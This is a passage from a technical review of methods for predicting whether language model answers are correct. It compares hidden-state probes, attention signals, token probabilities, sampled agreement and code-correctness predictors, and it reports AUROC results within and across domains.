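Ha and Vo also suggest that the hidden states for common-sense questions may already contain the information in the added features. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* provides some support for this. A linear regression could recover much of a text's log-probability from the hidden states, and adding the log-probability to a grammar probe brought little benefit. If so, giving token probability a low weight would not hurt in-domain performance. It could still hurt performance on a new task if the probe had learned to get the same information from a direction that also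 contains dataset-specific cues.

### Training in separate stages

The simplest way to reduce overfitting is to compress the hidden states to a few numbers before adding the simple features. After Kirin compressed only the hidden states, the merged probe reached an AUROC of 0.734 on a new set of logic questions, compared with 0.683 for hidden states alone and 0.681 for the simple features alone. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over the simple features ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the improvement is uncertain.

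*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used full stacking on GSM8K to combine held-out scores from a hidden-state probe and a perturbation-based detector. The combined score beat the better of the two by 0.011 for Llama, 0.014 for Mistral and 0.004 for Qwen. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) combined detectors for models that process images, and found that stacking did better in most cases than other methods, including joining all the features.

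The stacking result on GSM8K and Kirin's result are both in-domain. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) compared a one-stage and a two-stage predictor on new datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B. It measured how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of good answers at each layer, then compressed these distances to ten numbers. The one-stage predictor was a single linear regression on the ten numbers and the answer's probability. The two-stage predictor trained a regression on the ten numbers alone, then combined its score with the answer's probability using a separate rule.

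In-domain, the single regression had a better average rank among the methods tested than separate stages did (2.94 against 3.44, where lower is better). The order reversed when the researchers trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out. Separate stages then averaged 1.71, the answer's probability alone 2.29 and the single regression 3.00. The single regression probably overfit the training datasets. It had only 11 inputs, so thousands of hidden-state values can't have outweighed the answer's probability.

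This is the best evidence here for any of the remedies, but most of the advantage over the answer's probability alone came from one dataset, MMLU. The prediction-rejection ratio there was 0.770 for separate stages and 0.405 for the answer's probability. The other six results, from four datasets, averaged 0.37 for separate stages and 0.36 for the answer's probability.

### Penalties and held-out domains

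A builder can also penalize weights on the hidden states more heavily than weights on the added features. With hidden-state weights w and added-feature weights v, training would minimize

prediction error + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂‖v‖², with λ₁ much larger than λ₂

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A very large λ₁ in effect removes the hidden states, and setting λ₁ equal to λ₂ gives the ordinary penalty.

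Medical researchers have tested similar ideas because they often have a few clinical measurements and thousands of genetic ones. Hornung and Wright (2019), in *Block Forests*, compared ten methods on 20 datasets. A linear method with a separate penalty for each kind of data had an average rank of 5.45, which was better than its ordinary version (6.45) but level with a standard random forest. The separate-penalty method did very well on some datasets and poorly on most.

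Their own method randomizes which kinds of data a random forest considers at each branch. With clinical and gene-activity data, it beat the standard forest on 17 of the 20 datasets. It could suit a probe like Ha and Vo's because it addresses the problem of added features that few branches consider. However, the tests on these datasets were also in-domain.

Another approach is to fit a model to the few features first and then use the larger set only to improve that model's predictions. *Challenges in the Integration of Omics and Non-Omics Data* describes this for clinical models. For a correctness predictor, the builder would fit a logistic regression on the token features, fix its weights and then train the probe to improve its predictions. Any information that both inputs contain would then come from the token features. *Priority-Lasso* reports that its method was more accurate than an ordinary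 linear method in a leukaemia example, but its method had the worst average rank in Hornung and Wright's comparison.

All these methods have settings, and a builder who tunes them on the training dataset will again favour whatever works best there. The builder could instead tune them on a different domain. With Ha and Vo's data, for example, the builder could train probes on MMLU with several values of λ₁, keep the probe that does best on RACE, and test it on SWAG. None of these experiments used this approach to set the weights. It would require graded answers from at least two domains before the final test, and a setting that works on RACE could still fail on SWAG if the option probabilities are less informative there.

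## Mixing hidden states, attention and token probabilities across domains

A language model computes hidden states, attention weights and token probabilities as it writes an answer, so a predictor can combine all three without sampling more answers or asking the model how confident it is. Ha and Vo combined hidden states with token probabilities but did not test the token probabilities alone on a new task. Two projects from 2026 tested a wider range of inputs, both separately and combined.

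Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets in three groups:

- short answers: TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA
- multiple choice: ARC (science exams) and CommonsenseQA
- yes-or-no questions: BoolQ and StrategyQA

They used about 1,000 questions per dataset, 80% for training, and five open-weight models, including Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every input went into the same kind of linear probe, so differences in the results come from the inputs, not the training method.

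### What the probes read

The mean embedding is the average of the model's hidden states over all layers and all tokens of the answer. It is a raw input, with one number for each of the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3 8B's hidden states.

Other inputs come from attention. As a model writes a token, each of its attention heads spreads weight over the earlier tokens. The lookback ratio compares the average weight a on a token of the prompt with the average weight b on a token of the answer so far:

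lookback ratio = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.02 and b is 0.03, the ratio is 0.4. Each head in each layer has its own ratio. A second attention input, called recent attention here, is the weight each head puts on the two tokens just before the current one.

The top-m probabilities are the ten highest next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer. A layer-wise version converts every layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and keeps the top ten from each.

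Internal variance is a merged input with only three numbers. One is the entropy of the next-token predictions. The other two, circular variance and the covariance determinant, measure how much the hidden states differ between layers. Circular variance scales each layer's hidden state to length 1, averages the results and subtracts the length of that average from 1. It is 0 if all the hidden states point the same way and 0.29 for two at right angles. The covariance determinant is larger when the layers' hidden states vary more and are less correlated.

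### Results in-domain and after transfer

The table gives AUROCs. The in-domain column averages all five models, but the transfer columns cover only Qwen3 8B, so the drops from in-domain to transfer are approximate. "Distances" measure how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of correct training answers at each layer.

| Input | Numbers per answer (Qwen3 8B) | In-domain | Same-task transfer | Cross-task transfer |
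|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding | 4,096 | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Recent attention | 2,304 | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Recent attention + maximum probability | 2,305 | 0.820 | 0.778 | 0.567 |
| Distances | 37 | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |
| Distances + maximum probability | 38 | 0.660 | 0.578 | 0.515 |
| Layer-wise top-m probabilities | 360 | 0.765 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
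| Top-m probabilities | 10 | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 3 | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Maximum probability | 1 | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

In-domain, the mean embedding beats internal variance by 0.07. It leads by 0.04 on another dataset of the same kind and trails by 0.11 on a new kind of task. The lookback ratio transfers very well within a task but performs close to chance across tasks. Srey and colleagues found the same broad pattern with Gemma 3 12B, although the ranking of the inputs changed a lot and none was best throughout.

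Adding the maximum probability raised in-domain AUROC by 0.012 for the distances, which come from hidden states, and by 0.009 for recent attention. The gains were larger across tasks, at 0.057 and 0.037, but both combinations still scored below the maximum probability alone. As in Ha and Vo's experiment, merging only partly offset the failure of one input.

Internal variance, by contrast, beat each of its three parts in every condition. Of these parts, the covariance determinant scored highest across tasks, at 0.661. Entropy scored 0.583 in-domain and 0.421 across tasks.

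This evidence for merging may be weaker than it looks, because the individual signals may be better than their scores suggest. The covariance determinant scored 0.529 in-domain and 0.717 after same-task transfer, but changing the dataset shouldn't improve a signal. Srey and colleagues explain that training a linear probe on one input mostly just sets whether high values predict a correct or an incorrect answer, and that this direction was unstable. A signal with an AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.30 if the direction is wrong, and the two average to 0.50. Some of the apparent gain from merging could therefore come from a more reliable choice of direction.

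### Merging or replacing

Internal variance could do well because it merges different signals, or because it replaces thousands of dataset-specific values with a few general ones. The comparison with the mean embedding changes both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations. A direct test would compare hidden states alone, internal variance alone and both together.

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has all three. They computed internal variance for every token and trained a small transformer on the whole sequence. These are average AUROCs for Ministral 8B on seven question-answering datasets. The in-domain figures are the transfer scores plus the reported drops.

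| Inputs | In-domain | Trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.712 | 0.494 |
| Internal variance | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.587 |

Merging the features worked best in-domain, but leaving out the hidden states worked better after transfer. The difference is only 0.019 on one model, so it is weak evidence that the hidden states hurt prediction, though better evidence that they added nothing useful on new datasets. Even internal variance lost 0.12, much more than in the later study of Qwen3 8B, so its robustness also depends on the model, the datasets or how the predictor uses it.

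Having fewer inputs probably doesn't fully explain the advantage. The in-domain figure for hidden states, 0.712, matches a version that Srey and colleagues had compressed to ten principal components, while the full hidden states averaged 0.707 on the same datasets. If the transfer test used the compressed version, hidden states did no better than guessing even with only ten numbers per token. In the later study, ten top-m probabilities also did worse across tasks than the 4,096 numbers of the mean embedding.

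Which features are used seems to matter more than how many. Principal components depend on the training data, while the formulas for internal variance are the same on every dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar failure with two dimensions chosen to predict the quality of long answers. They partly separated good answers from bad ones in-domain, but this separation mostly disappeared when the dimensions came from a different task. Probes trained on each task still worked there, so the hidden states kept the information, but its relationship to correctness changed between tasks.

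Raw hidden states might also do better with a stronger penalty on large weights. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that compressing hidden states and tuning this penalty were substitutes, and that tuning the penalty worked marginally better. The probes in the 19-input comparison had about 800 training questions per dataset and relied on early stopping to limit overfitting, so some of the apparent benefit of compact inputs could come from limiting what the probe can fit. However, a stronger penalty would not correct the problem when the direction a probe relies on changes between tasks.

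### Larger probes and more labels

A more powerful probe could in principle find a rule that holds across domains. Srey and colleagues tried small neural networks in place of the linear probe. The networks improved predictions from some weak inputs but didn't consistently improve transfer.

One comparison trained probes on Qwen3 8B's hidden state at the last token, using 128 labelled claims from short biographies. A neural network with 32 hidden units scored 0.737 on other claims from those biographies, slightly above the linear probe's 0.724. On eight other sets of text, the network scored lower than the linear probe every time, averaging 0.572 compared with 0.608.

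A larger probe may gain little even in-domain. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that a regularized logistic regression matched or beat twelve more complex designs, with an AUROC of 0.952. They used paired examples on three models of about 7 billion parameters. This setting is easier than most of the tests here, and the result doesn't show whether the probe transfers to new tasks.

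Extra labels from one domain also helped mainly in that domain. When Srey and colleagues raised the number of labelled biography claims from 64 to 256, the linear probe's AUROC on biographies rose from 0.648 to 0.782. Its average on the other eight sets rose only from 0.581 to 0.620.

### Long open-ended answers

In the study's hardest transfer test, Srey and colleagues trained linear probes on about 7,000 graded short answers pooled from the seven benchmark datasets, then applied them to individual claims in long texts about people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each claim was true. The training data included no labelled claims from the long texts.

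The table gives average AUROCs over eight sets of claims. Entropy and semantic entropy need no training.

| Score | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Layer-wise top-m probabilities | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Average of the previous three probes | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
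| Entropy | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Internal variance beat the hidden-state probe on Qwen and Llama and matched it on Gemma. Entropy, one of internal variance's three inputs, did at least as well on its own as internal variance on all three models. The two hidden-state measures and 7,000 labels therefore added nothing to the average ranking. Low entropy was always treated as a sign that an answer was probably right, which avoids the problem that made entropy look so weak in the earlier comparison.

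Averaging three separately trained probes was a fairly safe choice. The average was never more than 0.015 below the best of the three, and it beat all of them on Gemma even though the lookback probe was worse than guessing there. But it never beat entropy by more than 0.01, which is about the size of the standard errors.

The probes can use the internals of a different model from the one that wrote the text. When Qwen3 4B read claims written by Qwen3 8B, the average of the three probes scored 0.694, compared with 0.673 using Qwen3 8B's own internals. Results varied with the choice of reading model, and Gemma 3 12B reached only 0.623 on the same claims. A similar setup could let people apply merged internal signals to text from closed models.

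### Hidden states, attention and probabilities in two languages

CrossHallu uses a small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, to detect false answers. Its developers tested it on six open-weight models: Ministral 8B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 14B, Aya, and the Arabic-focused ALLaM and SILMA. The questions came from TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset.

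The inputs fall into three families, which summarize hidden states, attention and token probabilities. The hidden-state family describes how the states change between successive layers, using cosine similarity and the size of the shift in their distributions. The developers trained the network on each family, each pair and all three together, so CrossHallu is a better test of merging than the 19-input comparison. CrossHallu can't show the effect of replacing raw hidden states, because its hidden-state inputs are already summaries.

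These AUROCs are averages over the six models and both directions of each transfer. The last row takes whichever single family did best on the test data for each model and direction.

| Inputs | In-domain | New language | New dataset | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 0.556 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| Attention | 0.620 | 0.611 | 0.585 | 0.581 |
| Token probabilities | 0.620 | 0.578 | 0.605 | 0.542 |
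| Hidden states + attention | 0.681 | 0.593 | 0.651 | 0.598 |
| Hidden states + probabilities | 0.708 | 0.581 | 0.675 | 0.605 |
| Attention + probabilities | 0.678 | 0.637 | 0.660 | 0.595 |
| All three | 0.715 | 0.605 | 0.687 | 0.619 |
| Best single family each time | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.678 | 0.621 |

Combining hidden states, attention and token probabilities beat always using hidden states alone by 0.03 to 0.06. The combination beat the best single family in each setting by about 0.01 in-domain and on a new dataset, lost to it by 0.025 in a new language, and was level with it when both the dataset and the language changed. It won 23 of the 36 individual transfer tests, which is respectable because the best single family was chosen using the test data, giving it an advantage.

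SILMA accounts for the loss in a new language. Its hidden-state detector scored 0.324 when trained on English and tested on Arabic, so it ranked most pairs of true and false answers in the wrong order. The merged detector had learned to rely on hidden states, and their relation to truth reversed in Arabic. It therefore reached only 0.433 with all three families, while attention and probabilities without hidden states reached 0.753. Without SILMA, all three families average 0.639 in a new language, ahead of attention and probabilities at 0.622.

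The best combination also changed with the direction of transfer, so one chosen from results in one direction could easily be a bad choice for the other. For Ministral, hidden states and attention did best from English to Arabic (0.661), but attention and probabilities did best from Arabic to English (0.668). For ALLaM, attention alone scored 0.682 from English TruthfulQA to HalluScore, compared with 0.577 for all three families combined. In the opposite direction, all three combined did best, at 0.615.

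Results involving HalluScore are less certain because the models got most of its questions wrong. The reported F1 scores imply that about 96% of Phi-4-mini's 827 answers were false, leaving only about 36 true ones. When tested on HalluScore for this model, a detector trained on HalluScore scored 0.570, while one trained on Arabic TruthfulQA scored 0.718. CrossHallu attributes such improvements to cleaner training examples in TruthfulQA, but HalluScore may just have had too few true answers to learn from.

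The labels also differ slightly from correctness, because "I don't know" counted as not false. All three datasets contain general questions, many designed to elicit false answers, so the experiment tests changes of language and dataset but not a change to a different task such as mathematics.

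## Building sampled agreement into a hidden-state detector

Most of the combinations described so far reduce the hidden states to a score and then merge it with a measure of agreement. Agreement can also be part of the hidden-state detector, either as the label the detector is trained to predict, which requires no sampling after training, or as an input, which requires new samples for every question.

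### Agreement as the training target

A semantic entropy probe predicts from a single hidden state whether a model's answers to a question would vary a lot. Kossen and colleagues train one as follows:

1. Ask the model each training question with the randomness turned off, and store a hidden state.
2. Sample ten more answers to the question and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Divide the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group.
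4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the group from the hidden state.

Once trained, the probe needs no samples. It returns the probability that entropy is high, which serves as an error score. Training doesn't require graded answers, so it can use questions whose correct answers are unknown.

The cut-off between high and low is the value that makes each group as uniform as possible. It minimizes

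Σ_low (H − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (H − H̄_high)²

where H is a question's entropy and H̄ is the average in its group. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.61 and 2.30, the best cut-off lies between 0.50 and 1.61. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well.

A semantic entropy probe reads only hidden states once trained, so it isn't strictly a merged predictor. It still tests whether a probe learns something more general from sampled agreement than from correctness grades. However, its training labels mark an error repeated in every sample as a confident answer.

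### Comparison with correctness probes

Kossen and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions, without giving the models any passages to read. They used the older models Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. In-domain, the two probes did about equally well. The semantic entropy probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.020 below to 0.028 above the other probe's, depending on the model and on whether it gave short or full-sentence answers. On datasets not used in training, the semantic entropy probe scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.022 to 0.105. It still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers.

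Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better transfer. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so the hidden states may represent it more directly than they represent correctness, which depends on outside facts and noisy grading. A correctness probe may also learn cues specific to its training dataset.

One of their experiments supports the idea that the probe detects uncertainty. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained on questions without passages.

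A probe trained on entropy labels can still learn shortcuts. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers to vary. On that dataset, probes on even the early layers of Llama 2 7B predicted entropy very well, and Kossen and colleagues think they were probably just recognizing yes-or-no questions.

Later in-domain results favour correctness probes. In Phillips and colleagues' tests on four small models, the semantic entropy probe beat the correctness probe in only 3 of 12 cases, all on BioASQ, and its average AUROC was 0.693, against 0.727. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared the two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, using the same four datasets as Kossen and colleagues. The semantic entropy probe scored lower in all twelve settings, averaging 0.805 against 0.854 for a correctness probe on the last token.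 Fujikawa and Sato trained on up to 4,000 questions per dataset, twice as many as Kossen and colleagues used for short answers, which may have helped the correctness probe more.

Neither comparison tested semantic entropy probes on a new dataset, so the evidence for their transfer advantage still comes from the 2024 results. That advantage may also depend on how narrow the training data was. According to the paper's appendix, each probe in the summary results was trained on a single dataset, though a figure caption describes training on all datasets but one. Cho and colleagues found that correctness probes for newer models transferred much better after training on several datasets, so a correctness probe trained on only one may be a weak baseline.

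### Treating an answer as a bag of tokens

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduces HaMI, a hidden-state detector that can also take agreement as an input. It is designed so that no one has to choose in advance which token to read. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is wrong, but in a longer sentence the error could be anywhere. The graded answers don't help locate it, because each grade applies to the whole answer.

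The method comes from multiple instance learning, which trains on labelled bags of unlabelled items. Here each answer is a bag of tokens. A wrong answer should contain at least a few tokens that signal an error, and a right answer should contain none. A small neural network computes an error score from each token's hidden state, and the answer's score is the average of its k highest token scores. To get k, divide the number of tokens in the answer by ten, round down and add one, so a 25-token answer uses its three highest scores.

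Training compares wrong answers with right ones and minimizes

loss = 1 − (average of the top k scores in a wrong answer) + (average of the top k scores in a right answer)

If these averages are 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.5. Lowering the loss raises the most suspicious tokens' scores in wrong answers and reduces them in right answers. A second term penalizes large differences between neighbouring tokens' scores, because each token depends on the ones before it.

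### Where semantic probability enters

Semantic probability is the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning as the answer under test. Fujikawa and Sato sample five answers per question, including the one they score, so the value runs from 0.2 to 1. They group two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This test is looser than the two-way test in semantic entropy and would group a full date with the year alone.

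HaMI uses semantic probability P to rescale the hidden state h of every token before the network reads it:

h′ = (1 + λP) × h

With λ = 1, the setting in both papers, the hidden states double in length if all five samples agree and grow by 20% if none of the others match. Their direction doesn't change. The same rescaling takes place in training and in use, so both require samples. (Niu and colleagues reserve the name HaMI for this version and call the plain one HaMI*.)

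Here P changes every input at once. If P were instead added as one more input, a classifier with 4,096 others could easily give it little weight. The network also has to learn from the grades how the length of the hidden state relates to correctness, since nothing in the formula specifies that high agreement makes a correct answer more likely.

Fujikawa and Sato examined what trained networks do with the rescaling. As long as it doesn't switch any of the network's units on or off, its effect on a token's error score z, before conversion to a probability, is exactly

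z′ = z − λP × C

where C measures how sensitive that token's score is to scale. Agreement therefore acts much like a term in a weighted sum, except that its weight C depends on the hidden state.

On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, P averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.45 for wrong ones, and C was also higher for right answers (18.9 against 13.8). Rescaling therefore lowered the error score by an average of 17.8 for right answers and only 7.1 for wrong ones, which helps to separate them. The pattern was the same for all three models and four datasets. Fujikawa and Sato also prove that if right answers are common enough, rescaling increases the average margin, meaning how far scores fall on the correct side of zero. They point out that a larger average margin doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

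When a model repeats a wrong answer in every sample, P is 1, which tends to lower the error score, but the formula suggests that the direction of the hidden states can still reveal the error. A score that multiplies by disagreement, like CoCoA, would miss it because the disagreement, and therefore the score, is close to zero.

### Leaving one dataset out

Fujikawa and Sato tested transfer by training each detector on three of the four datasets and testing it on the fourth. They did this for three models, which gives twelve settings. They chose layers and stopping points without using the held-out dataset. All four datasets consist of short factual questions, so this tests transfer between datasets for the same task.

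They compared both versions of HaMI with two detectors that use only hidden states, converting each token's hidden state into 256 features. One detector uses max pooling, which keeps each feature's highest value across the answer and so can combine evidence from different tokens. The other uses mean pooling, which averages each feature over all tokens. The table gives average AUROCs, with drops calculated before rounding.

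| Detector | In-domain | Held-out dataset | Drop | Settings where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaMI with semantic probability | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.019 | 7 |
| Max pooling | 0.888 | 0.851 | 0.036 | 5 |
| Mean pooling | 0.869 | 0.829 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Plain HaMI | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.046 | 0 |

Semantic probability raised plain HaMI's score by 0.026 in-domain and by 0.054 on held-out datasets. Fujikawa and Sato attribute this to measuring agreement afresh on the new answers, which makes its value independent of the training data. The largest failure, which came when they held out BioASQ with Llama 3.1 8B, fits this explanation. Plain HaMI fell from 0.862 to 0.689 and max pooling from 0.899 to 0.779, but HaMI with semantic probability fell only from 0.903 to 0.862.

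This explanation is incomplete. The samples come from the new dataset, but the network learned how to use them from the training datasets, and what it learned works only if a given level of agreement means about the same thing in both. That was likely here, because all four datasets used the same prompt and the same number of samples. Transfer to a multiple-choice test would be harder, because wrong answers agree by chance more often.

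### Comparison with agreement alone

The transfer table omits an obvious baseline, semantic probability without a detector. Fujikawa and Sato report its AUROC elsewhere in the paper but don't state whether the figures come from training or test answers. This probably matters little, since nothing was fitted to produce the figures and the average values of P are similar in both sets. The next table averages results over the four datasets for each model, and its last three columns show results on held-out datasets.

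| Model | Semantic probability alone | Plain HaMI | HaMI with semantic probability | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.834 | 0.757 | 0.857 | 0.814 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.813 | 0.837 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Agreement is the better of HaMI's two ingredients for the smallest model, and hidden states are better for the other two. The merged detector beat the better ingredient in all twelve settings, by 0.014 to 0.051. This is unusually good evidence that merging can help on a new dataset, because the gain can't come just from replacing a failed hidden-state detector with agreement.

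Max pooling uses the hidden states better than plain HaMI does, and for the two larger models it matched the merged detector without any sampling. The merged detector's clear advantage is on Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored higher on all four datasets. Some of its other leads are tiny, such as 0.869 against 0.867 on Natural Questions with Llama 3.3 70B. Fujikawa and Sato don't report results for max pooling with semantic probability added, which would show whether agreement still helps a stronger hidden-state detector.

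The hidden states also remained useful in these tests. Plain HaMI's lowest AUROC on a held-out dataset was 0.689, well above what Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained probes scored on mathematics. If the hidden states were that uninformative, the merged detector could do worse than agreement alone. None of these papers tests HaMI on a change like the one from trivia to mathematics.

### Sampling cost and long answers

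HaMI with semantic probability took 7 to 34 times as long as just generating the answer. The average time rose from 0.40 to 13.73 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6.12 to 42.04 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. For the two smaller models, calls to GPT-4o mini to compare the answers' meanings took 82% to 88% of the total time. A small comparison model on the same machine would probably be much faster, but generating the four extra answers alone took about four times as long as generating the original. Max pooling typically added 0.5% to the time.

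The extra samples brought no benefit on long answers. Fujikawa and Sato ran an in-domain test on LongFact++, a collection of answers with a typical length of about 740 tokens, in which a language model with web search had checked the names and other specific items. They counted an answer as wrong if at least 10% of the checked items were unsupported. These are the AUROCs for the Instruct versions of two Llama models:

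| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.493 | 0.534 |
| Last-token correctness probe | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| Plain HaMI | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| HaMI with semantic probability | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Max pooling | 0.783 | 0.739 |

Both methods that rely on agreement probably do worse because they treat a long answer as a single unit of meaning. A typical answer had 13 or 14 checked items, and two answers can agree on the main points while getting different details wrong. Measuring agreement separately for each claim would avoid this problem, as Chauhan and colleagues did with their paragraphs about rivers and mushrooms. HaMI instead applies one semantic probability to every token in the answer.

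## Question difficulty as a shared cue in code and reasoning

A predictor can rank answers well just by recognizing which questions the model finds hard, without judging the answers themselves. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 10% right. A predictor that identifies only whether a question is easy or hard reaches an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

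### Pooled and within-question AUROC

The 0.90 is the probability that the predictor ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The right answer comes from an easy question 90% of the time, and the wrong answer comes from a hard question 90% of the time. The predictor ranks the pair correctly when both are true, which happens in 81% of pairs, and incorrectly when neither is, which happens in 1%. In the other 18%, the questions are both easy or both hard, so the answers tie, which adds 0.09.

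An AUROC computed over all answers together is called pooled. Within-question AUROC uses only pairs of answers to the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as

pooled = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, and "between" is the AUROC on all the other pairs. Most tests grade one answer per question, so λ is 0 and the result doesn't measure how well a score ranks answers to the same question. Grading many answers per question hardly changes the pooled AUROC, because nearly all the pairs still come from different questions. The share was about 99% in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open-weight reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. A certainty score based on token probabilities had a pooled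 AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question.

Bulut also measured how well difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct, using 192,315 graded answers from DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. Each answer's score was the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were correct. The score doesn't use the text of the problem or the answer, but its AUROC was 0.873.

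In a second test, Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe scored 0.849 with attempts pooled across problems, but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. The second score covers the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers, each with 256 attempts. Bulut also trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state. It scored at most 0.556 within problems, so the early hidden states contain a little information about whether a particular attempt will succeed.

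### Which signals can separate two answers

Semantic entropy and a probe that reads the end of the question each give one value per question, so their within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Phillips and colleagues combined only these two signals, so any improvement over entropy alone came from better predictions of which questions the model would get wrong.

Other versions of the three signals can differ between answers. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared them on ten answers per question from four factual datasets. Their probe read the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer, and agreement was the share of samples that gave the same answer. These are the within-question AUROCs:

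| Model | Probe | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 |

All three signals carry some information about individual answers, but much less than their pooled scores suggest. On TriviaQA, the Qwen probe scored 0.948 when answers to different questions were pooled, but 0.743 when answers were compared only with others to the same question. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was only about as accurate as majority voting. Xi and colleagues didn't combine the signals, so it isn't known whether doing so would better separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

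### Predicting whether a program works

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested pooled and within-problem ranking on code when the benchmark or programming language changed. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs per problem, then asked each model whether each of its programs was correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No". They ran the benchmark's tests to determine which programs worked.

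They compared six predictors from four families:

| Family | Predictor | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Confidence | The probability of "Yes", or of the answer the model gave |
| Sampled agreement | EigenScore | How widely the hidden states of several programs for one problem are spread |
| Hidden states | Probe | The hidden state at the end of the judging prompt |
| Hidden states | LAT | A direction separating working from failing programs for the same problem |
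| Causal features | Value probe | Six numbers from the hidden state that control the verdict |
| Causal features | Counterfactual simulation | The effect of copying those six numbers into other runs |

Confidence here is a token probability, much like P(True). The experiment doesn't include confidence that the model states in words or numbers.

The two targets were whether the program works and whether the model's verdict on it is right. If the model rejects a failing program, its verdict is right even though the program is wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) gives another reason to separate the targets. It found that a direction fitted to correctness labels often gave higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to right answers it rejected.

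Campos and colleagues tested the change of benchmark with LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. They tested the change of language with the same LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, and no problem appeared in both training and testing. The table gives pooled AUROCs for predicting whether the program works, with the benchmarks labelled "Live" and "Big".

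| Model and predictor | Live, trained on Live | Live, trained on Big | Big, trained on Big | Big, trained on Live | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, confidence | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen, probe | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen, value probe | 0.838 | 0.815 | 0.664 | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.648 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
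| gpt-oss, probe | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.575 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.803 | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.638 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

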